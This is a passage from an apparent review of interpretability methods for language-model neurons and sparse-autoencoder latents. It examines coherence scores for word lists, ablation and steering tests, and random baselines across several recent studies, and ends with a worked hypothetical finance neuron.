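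The failed swap shows that the neuron does not control the answer alone, but it doesn't rule out a contribution. When one neuron gets the value for 2000, thousands of others still have their values for 2023, and these may well determine the output. However, a claim such as "this is where the model stores the year" does need the swap to work.

### Descriptions of what a unit promotes

Explanations based on activating text may fail tests of a unit's effect on the output because they describe only what activates the unit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore tested descriptions against both what activates a unit and how it affects the output.

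In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers held the unit at a high activation while the model being studied continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They did the same with two random units. A judge then chose which of the three sets of text matched the description, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

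Descriptions based on activating passages did better on the input test, and those based on vocabulary projection or TokenChange did better on the output test, often by wide margins. For the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, 86 per cent of the descriptions from activating passages passed the input test, compared with 71 per cent of those from vocabulary projection. A description would pass by chance about half the time, so 71 per cent is not very impressive. Combining both sources usually gave the best results on both tests.

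The group also read the two kinds of description for 100 latents from Gemma-2 that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 per cent of the latents. For 23 per cent, the output-side description was a more general version of the input-side one. For another 23 per cent, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one latent was active on political events and milestones and promoted words about days, weeks and months. For the other 13 per cent, the descriptions had no clear relation.

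The words a latent promotes or suppresses can still help to find text that activates it. The group took 1,850 latents that a public database listed as dead, meaning that no text in its sample activated them, and tried prompts containing those words. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the latents that read the running vector and 9 per cent of those that read MLP layers. In nearly three quarters of these cases, a single word after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. However, each latent got about 1,600 prompts, and some might have become active on random words too. Trying the same number of prompts with random words would test this.

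### Liu and Deng's test of word lists

Liu and Deng come closest to testing whether a good word list predicts an effect on the model. They flag a latent as "semantic" if it passes thresholds on three criteria. Its top ten tokens must have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its output scores must be concentrated on a few tokens, as measured by the entropy of the top 100.

The researchers chose these measures from 23 candidates. The others include how many tokens are duplicates, how much of the total score the top tokens hold, whether tokens share a prefix or capitalisation, and how long the tokens are. None of the 23 uses co-occurrence in text, so the study provides evidence about spelling, embeddings and score concentration, but no direct evidence about NPMI, UMass or C_V.

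About a quarter of latents pass the output-side tests, 24.0 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. This share mostly reflects the thresholds, so it shouldn't be read as the share of latents that mean something. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so half the latents in that layer pass each one by design. In Gemma-2-9B, the average correlations between the three measures range from 0.53 to 0.69. If the measures were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, about 28 per cent of latents in that layer would pass all three thresholds. Across all layers of Gemma-2-9B, half the latents pass when the thresholds are set at the 25th percentile, and a tenth pass when they are set at the 75th.

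The pattern across layers is more informative because it barely changes with the thresholds. In Gemma-2, more latents pass in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate matrices for reading and predicting tokens, almost no latents pass on the output side in the early layers, and over half do in the last one. On the input side, the pass rate starts very high and is negligible after the first third of the model. An output-side word list from an early layer of a model with separate matrices will probably look like noise, even if the unit has an obvious meaning on the input side.

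As a check, Llama-3-70B classified each latent by whether its top five tokens had one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed with the flag about 92 per cent of the time. But the check included only latents that passed all three thresholds or failed all three. It left out the hard cases, which pass one or two thresholds and, by the same rough calculation, would make up about 44 per cent of latents in the calibration layer.

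To test whether flagged latents affect the output, Liu and Deng then ablated them, which means setting their activations to zero. They sampled 100 flagged latents in each of eight layers in two models. For each latent, they took the passage that activated it most, cut the passage off where the activation peaked, and measured how far ablation moved the next-token score of the latent's top-ranked token. Where possible, they paired each flagged latent with a control latent that failed all three thresholds, had an output direction of nearly the same length, and was active at the same position. Such a control existed for 51 to 99 of the 100 latents, depending on the layer.

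| Layer | Median change, flagged latent | Median change, control | Pairs in which the flagged latent had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16 layers, the flagged latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, with median changes of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other latent. A change of 0.8 multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 does so by about 1,200. These large effects show that vocabulary projection can identify a token that the latent influences in a running model, even when many layers separate the latent from the output.

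The comparison with the controls is much weaker evidence than it looks, because both ablations are measured on the flagged latent's own top token. The control latent has no particular reason to affect that token, so we would expect ablating it to have a smaller effect. A fairer comparison would also measure the control on its own top token. That would show whether a latent with a coherent list affects its listed words more than a latent with an incoherent list does.

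The controls may also have been less active than the flagged latents. Ablation removes the activation times the output direction. Liu and Deng match the length of the direction but don't mention matching the activation, and they chose each passage because the flagged latent was at its strongest there. They report that removing flagged latents changed the whole next-token distribution far more than removing controls. This answers the objection about the choice of token but not the one about activation, because a more active latent would also have a larger effect on the whole distribution.

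The test's biggest gap for studying concepts is that it covers only one token in one passage. If ablating the latent changes the score of "freezer", we know that the latent affects that token, but not whether it affects "snow", "winter" or "frostbite". The study also reports absolute values of the changes, so an ablation that made the token more likely would count as a success.

A researcher could test the wider concept with words that are not on the list. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) defines a ratio for artificial data whose true features are known. It divides the drop in the targeted feature by the average change in all the others, and a ratio near 1 means that the ablation caused only general disturbance. The paper applies this test even to latents that match a known feature perfectly, because a perfect match is still a correlation. The same ratio would work for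 words. Suppose ablating a cinema neuron lowers the scores of 20 unlisted film words by 0.30 on average, while equally common words from other subjects change by 0.05. The ratio is 6, which supports the claim about cinema much better than the top token alone would.

Some latents have no readable words but still affect the model. Liu and Deng also looked for latents that direct the next layer's attention to a small set of other latents. By their criterion, 54 per cent of latents in Gemma-2-9B and 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B do this in at least one part of the attention layer. Ablating them typically changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as ablating a matched control. In Gemma-2, latents without a clear word list tended to be more involved in attention than those with one. A low coherence score, even when it accurately describes a latent's word list, therefore doesn't show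 whether the latent affects the model.

### Random networks and random directions

A good result on a trained network is hard to interpret if the same procedure also finds meaning in an untrained one. Lim and Lauw's random token pools are one baseline for checking this, but they don't involve a network.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on the open Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model explain 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer.

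A random network can get good scores because it still treats each word consistently. "Market" starts out as the same vector every time, so a latent can be active only on "market", and the explanation "the word market" is then accurate. When the group gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance.

The latents in the random and trained networks did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, latents tended to be active on one or a few tokens in every layer. In the trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if the latents there respond to more abstract things. The group objects to using the average explanation score as proof that autoencoders find something extra in trained models, but explicitly does not claim that they find nothing extra.

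One of their randomised models would provide the stricter baseline that Lim and Lauw's search lacked. It keeps the trained embeddings and output matrix and randomises everything else, so any coherence in its projected word lists would come from the output matrix. Subtracting its coherence score from that of the trained neurons would give a decent estimate of how much coherence the neurons add.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. One baseline fixes the output directions at random values, and another does the same to the input weights. A "soft-frozen" baseline lets each output direction change but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

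| Measure | Fully trained autoencoders | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most because it shows that even a test that changes the model can fail to separate learned directions from mostly random ones. Many claims about a unit require that it affect the output, but a measured effect needs a random control as much as a word list does.

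These baselines are not entirely random, though. The reconstruction figure matches the description of the soft-frozen version, so the other figures probably belong to it too. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. In Gemma-2-2B, where the running vector has 2,304 coordinates, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen autoencoder can therefore learn quite a lot, and even an autoencoder with completely fixed output directions learns when each latent should be active. The results are good evidence that the usual measures aren't enough to validate a latent, but weaker evidence that trained latents are no better than random ones.

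Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder reconstructed 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. So an autoencoder can reconstruct data fairly well even when most of the features it learns are wrong.

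### Interpretability and steering

Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite earlier work by Paulo and colleagues, who found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a score based on interventions. Readable units may therefore not be the ones that control the output, which would make an interpretability score a poor way to choose units for steering. Steering means raising a unit's activation to push the model's output towards a concept.

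*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* found a weak positive relation between interpretability and steering performance across 90 autoencoders from three language models. It measured interpretability with a detection-type score and steering with a language-model judge, which rated whether the output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Kendall's tau, which compares the two rankings pair by pair, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two autoencoders was better at steering about 65 per cent of the time.

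The relation was strongest, at 0.54, for autoencoders with about 50 latents active per token, and disappeared for those with hundreds. Steering was also poor overall, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2, so the ranking mostly compares autoencoders that steer badly.

The study then selected the latents that most changed how confident the model was in its top next tokens. Average steering scores rose to between 0.29 and 0.40, although these averages are somewhat inflated because the study kept the best-performing subset of latents for each autoencoder. Interpretability was almost uncorrelated with the improvement (tau = −0.069, with a confidence interval that includes zero).

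The paper takes this to mean that interpretability doesn't predict usefulness for the best steering latents. However, it measured the percentage gain, not the final score. An autoencoder whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200 per cent, while one that rises from 0.20 to 0.40 gains 100 per cent and still steers better. Interpretability could therefore be unrelated to the gain but still related to the final score. The comparison also uses averages for whole autoencoders, so a researcher can't use it to predict whether the more interpretable of two latents in the same autoencoder will steer better.

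## The dispute over what a high score shows

Researchers would disagree about what a high coherence score for a neuron's word list shows, even if lists made the same way from random directions rarely scored as well. The disagreement is mostly implicit, because among these researchers only Lim and Lauw score the neurons of a language model. The others write about latents or about interpretability in general, so readers have to infer their views of such a score from the standards they set.

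### A coherent list as evidence of a concept

Lim and Lauw take the most favourable view. They treat a concept in a neuron as something a group of words can describe, and they conclude that many GPT-2 neurons "may embody multiple distinct or related concepts".

The best argument for this view is that nothing in training requires the words a neuron promotes to occur together in Wikipedia. If they occur together much more often than the words in random lists, the simplest explanation is that the model groups them because they play a related role.

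*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) supports the idea that a neuron can carry several concepts in an orderly way, finding that each concept tends to occupy its own range of activation. For example, a neuron might be moderately active on finance and strongly active on sport. A vocabulary projection could list words from both themes but would not show when each applies.

The weak step in the argument is inferring that a neuron carries a concept because the words in its list are related. The output matrix can group related words by itself, and Lim and Lauw's random pools do not rule this out. Lim and Lauw also concede that a list may seem coherent to experts and incomprehensible to other people, so whether a neuron appears to carry a concept depends partly on who reads the list.

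### Latents as themes

Girrbach and Akata, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, agree that coherent word lists reveal themes, but they doubt that each theme belongs to a separate working part of the model. They discuss latents rather than neurons, and argue that latents are thematic components that combine to explain an embedding. They also argue that single latents may be poorly suited to controlling a model.

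Girrbach and Akata's argument starts from LDA, which assumes that each word in a document is produced by picking a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic. They extend this assumption to a document's embedding, a single vector that represents the whole document. In their version, each topic contributes small vectors instead of words. Each vector has a direction typical of its topic and a random strength, and the embedding is the sum of these vectors plus noise.

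They then make three assumptions:

- There are very many contributions, and each is very small, but their total stays finite.
- All contributions from one topic point in exactly the same direction.
- Given the document's mixture, the total strengths of different topics are independent.

With these assumptions, one can add up the contributions from each topic and describe the document by one number per topic. The embedding is then

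D = Wa + noise

where the columns of W are the topic directions and a contains the topic strengths. If an article is three quarters film and one quarter football and has a total strength of 4, then a is (3, 1). A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input in the same form.

The last step is to find the most probable a for a given embedding. Girrbach and Akata assume that all mixtures are equally likely and that the probability of a total strength falls exponentially as the total grows. The most probable a is then the one that minimises

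‖D − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β(a₁ + a₂ + …)

where σ is the size of the noise and β is the rate at which large totals become improbable. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the penalty on activity, which is 4β for the example article. This is the training objective of a standard sparse autoencoder. Some autoencoders instead allow a fixed number of latents to be active. For those, Girrbach and Akata replace the first assumption with a limit on the number of active topics and treat the encoder's choice of topics as an approximation.

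The derivation makes inconsistent assumptions about κ, a parameter that determines how closely a document's actual topic shares follow its intended mixture. It first treats the actual and intended shares as equal, which requires a large κ, but later sets κ to 1 to get the standard penalty. For an article meant to be 75 per cent film, the standard deviation of the actual film share is 4 percentage points if κ is 100 and 31 points if κ is 1. Starting from the simplified model with κ = 1 still gives the right objective, but the argument about many small, word-like contributions then no longer justifies it.

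A bigger problem is that other models lead to the same objective. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) derives it by assuming only that latents are sparse and independent and that the noise is Gaussian. The topic model is therefore one possible interpretation of a sparse autoencoder, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer it to plain sparse coding. The topic-model derivation also contains no variable for what a network later does with the vector, so it cannot show that latents are unsuited to steering.

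### How coherent the merged topics are

Girrbach and Akata trained an autoencoder with 3,072 latents on the document embeddings of each of five text collections. They merged the latents into between 50 and 500 topics and compared them with eight neural topic models. The language model Phi-4 rated how related each topic's top 20 words were, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also tested whether Phi-4 could spot a word added to five of the top 20, where a random guess would be right 17 per cent of the time. The study did not use NPMI.

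| Number of topics | Added word found, latent-based topics | Added word found, best other model | Rating, latent-based topics | Rating, best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54% | 45% | 77 | 70 |
| 200 | 47% | 38% | 76 | 68 |
| 500 | 40% | 32% | 71 | 60 |

The latent-based topics have a clear lead in both tests. Some of that lead may come from the merging step, which the other models did not have. This step groups latents whose words have similar embeddings, and so favours coherent lists.

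Girrbach and Akata also asked Phi-4 whether topics were relevant to particular documents. It rated active topics as relevant only 38 per cent of the time, though this was still better than 29 per cent for the best other model. They suggest that active topics are often broad and therefore hard to match to a document. Even so, a unit with a coherent list can be active on a text that does not seem to be about the listed subject.

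### Can a theme steer a model?

The claim that single latents control models poorly rests on earlier failures to steer models with them. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attribute those failures to the choice of latents. They give each latent an output score by raising its activation after the words "In my experience," and measuring how much more likely the latent's own top tokens become.

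Two of their latents from Google's Gemma-2 models show why the choice matters. The top five tokens are all forms of "primary" for one latent and all forms of "hair" for the other, so a coherence score could hardly separate the two lists. The "primary" latent is active mainly on the word "primary", but its output score is close to zero. Raising its activation a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". The "hair" latent has an output score of 0.81, and raising its activation by a suitable amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

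Arad and colleagues report that choosing latents by output score improves steering two- to threefold over published results. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the steering score rose to 0.546, compared with 0.191 in the earlier benchmark. But their own setup scored 0.293 before they selected any latents, so the selection itself slightly less than doubled the score. In layer 31, it raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt still worked much better, scoring about 1.07 in both layers.

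Combinations of latents can steer too. *Model Directions, Not Words* steers with the sum of the directions of all the latents in a topic, weighted by their importance. A judge picks the text that best fits the topic from equal numbers of steered and unsteered texts. With topics from the paper's version of LDA, the judge chose a steered text 84 to 99 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. Using all of a topic's latents worked better than using only the top one, five or ten. This fits Girrbach and Akata's idea that themes arise from combinations, but it also shows that one can steer with a theme.

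### From document embeddings to neurons

Girrbach and Akata's derivation applies to embeddings of whole documents. An autoencoder trained on a language model's token vectors treats each token as a separate document. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that latents at different positions are independent. But activations at different positions are strongly related. The preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80 per cent of the variance in a token's activation vector.

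Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, prove a related result for images. Rearranging an image's patches and their latents together does not change the autoencoder's loss. The same is true of tokens in a text, so training does not directly reward a latent for staying active throughout a passage on one theme. When the group added a preference for agreement between neighbouring patches, the autoencoder recovered known concepts from artificial data better in 288 of 300 settings.

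Many token-level latents follow wording or grammar more than themes. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists 15 latents in a single autoencoder that respond specifically to "the". *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that training an autoencoder to reconstruct single tokens rewards it for capturing surface details as well as meaning. Even latents that represent a concept often activate at scattered positions rather than throughout a passage, according to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026).

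Only half of the derivation applies to neurons. An MLP's output is also a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by an activation, but training optimizes those activations to help predict the next token, not to reconstruct a vector under a penalty.

Some neurons also look more like parts of a mechanism than like themes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement test. In another task, small sets of neurons handled single reasoning steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer. Calling neurons thematic components is therefore an analogy, and it is probably a poor one for some neurons.

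### Telling active from inactive text

Paulo and Belrose regard a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp its meaning and so tell the examples that activate it from those that do not. They do not discuss coherence scores for neurons. But if understanding a unit means being able to make this distinction, a word list is the wrong kind of evidence, because its coherence score is the same whatever activates the unit.

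This view has the advantage that new passages can prove an interpretation wrong. Someone who believes a neuron is about finance can predict which passages will activate it and then check, but they can't test their belief this way with a coherence score.

The test still does not measure how a unit affects the output. A person could recognise every passage that activates the "primary" latent without learning that the latent barely promotes "primary". Paulo and Belrose criticise scores that compare explanations with activations as entirely correlational, and the same criticism applies to their own test.

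### Claims about computation

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set a higher standard. They use the ladder of causation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates three kinds of question:

- Does A go together with B?
- Does changing A change B?
- In this particular case, would changing A have changed B?

Evidence that answers one kind of question does not automatically answer another. For example, if activations in a layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal can be read from that layer. This does not show that the model represents refusal there, because something in an earlier layer could affect both the activations and the refusal.

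Joshi and colleagues place automatic explanations of latents at the bottom of the ladder, even when the explanations predict activations on new text. They do not mention coherence scores for neurons, but they cite topic modelling as a case in which labels impose meaning on arbitrary clusters. By their standard, "this neuron encodes finance" is a claim about the model's computation, and supporting it would require at least an intervention.

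Defenders of word lists can fairly reply that a vocabulary projection uses the weights through which the neuron acts on the output, so the list is already a partial calculation of the neuron's effect. When Liu and Deng ablated latents with readable lists, the top token's score did change. But the projection doesn't show when the neuron is active or how much it matters compared with thousands of others.

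Joshi and colleagues do not think interventions settle everything either. If sentiment and topic always change together in the available text, no experiment on that text can show which of the two a unit represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls for both kinds of evidence. Under its criteria, a neuron would correspond to "blue" if it is strongly active whenever the word appears, stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue-related concepts when manipulated.

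### What the disagreement turns on

Part of the dispute is about the word "encodes". Lim and Lauw use it loosely, for a neuron that promotes a coherent group of words. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a common practical criterion, that a neuron represents a concept if its activation can classify the concept. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence from interventions. A unit can meet one of these standards and fail another. The "primary" latent may well be a good classifier for the word "primary", yet it has almost no effect on whether the model produces that word. People may agree on every measurement of such a unit and still disagree about whether it encodes the concept.

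Whether single neurons are the right unit to study is a factual question. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) distinguishes the hypothesis that neurons have a special role in storing information from the more general one that information lies in linear subspaces, of which single neurons are a special case. The difference matters for coherence scores. Suppose neuron A promotes finance and sport equally, while neuron B promotes finance and suppresses sport. When both are equally active, their effects on sport cancel, leaving only the promotion of finance. The words A promotes mix two subjects and may score badly, while those B promotes score well, although half of B's effect is on sport. Neither score shows that the two neurons work together to promote finance.

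Arora and colleagues found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, which makes single neurons more plausible as units than many researchers had assumed. But their circuits still contain sets of neurons. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) allows a neuron to cover several concepts and several neurons to cover one concept.

Researchers also disagree about whether a concept needs a short name. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations* notes that studies usually define a concept as a text description that people can understand. Paulo and Belrose reject the assumption that an interpretable latent must have a meaning that people can state briefly. In a small test with 40 latents, two people's scores for finding intruders correlated at 0.87, although neither person had a written description of the latents. *Understanding AI from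 the Inside* goes further and counts a reusable piece of information as a concept even if no person can interpret it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that some structures in models may need new words.

A coherence score can be computed without naming what a unit represents, but it depends on the vocabulary having suitable words. Girrbach and Akata ran into this problem with images. Some latents represented things that are hard to put into words, so their word distributions filled up with common words. A low score for such a unit is therefore due as much to the vocabulary as to the unit itself.

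### A hypothetical finance neuron

Suppose a GPT-2 neuron's ten most promoted words are "wholesale, price, demand, sell, product, value, market, markets, domestic, consumers". Lim and Lauw found this finance topic in neuron 245, with an NPMI of 0.197. In this invented case, however, the words are the neuron's top ten, not the result of a search. Suppose also that only one random direction in 1,000 scores as well, and that the researcher picked the neuron before seeing its score.

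The table applies each group's standards to this neuron.

| View | Likely conclusion from the list | Finding that should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and Lauw | The neuron carries a finance concept, perhaps among others | Finance documents activate the neuron no more than other documents do |
| Girrbach and Akata | The neuron adds a finance theme to a mixture | Raising this neuron alone steers text towards finance as well as raising a whole group does |
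| Paulo and Belrose | None yet | People can tell passages that activate the neuron from similar ones that do not |
| Joshi and colleagues | The neuron may affect predictions about finance | Ablating it lowers the scores of finance words, listed or not, more than ablating similar neurons does |

Suppose the researcher runs these tests and finds that finance documents activate the neuron more than other documents do, as Lim and Lauw would expect. But of 100 passages that activate it, 70 report prices and 30 are recipes or technical specifications that contain quantities. Once people notice the quantities, they can identify passages that activate the neuron fairly reliably. Paulo and Belrose would probably call the neuron interpretable but reject "finance" as a description of it.

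Ablating the neuron lowers the scores of 20 unlisted finance words by an average of only 0.02. The researcher then finds 50 neurons with similar word lists and similar individual effects. Ablating all 50 together lowers the scores by 1.5, more than the 1.0 sum of their separate effects, while the scores of words on other subjects hardly change. When only one neuron is missing, the others apparently make up for it. This result supports Girrbach and Akata's view that a theme belongs to a combination of units, but it also shows that the combination affects the model's predictions.

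Joshi and colleagues would still ask what else the test passages have in common. If all of them are formal business news, the 50 neurons might respond to formal writing rather than finance. The researcher could test this on a chat between teenagers selling trainers and a formal report on bird migration. If ablation lowers the scores of price words in the chat but barely changes the predictions for the bird report, formal style is no longer a good explanation.
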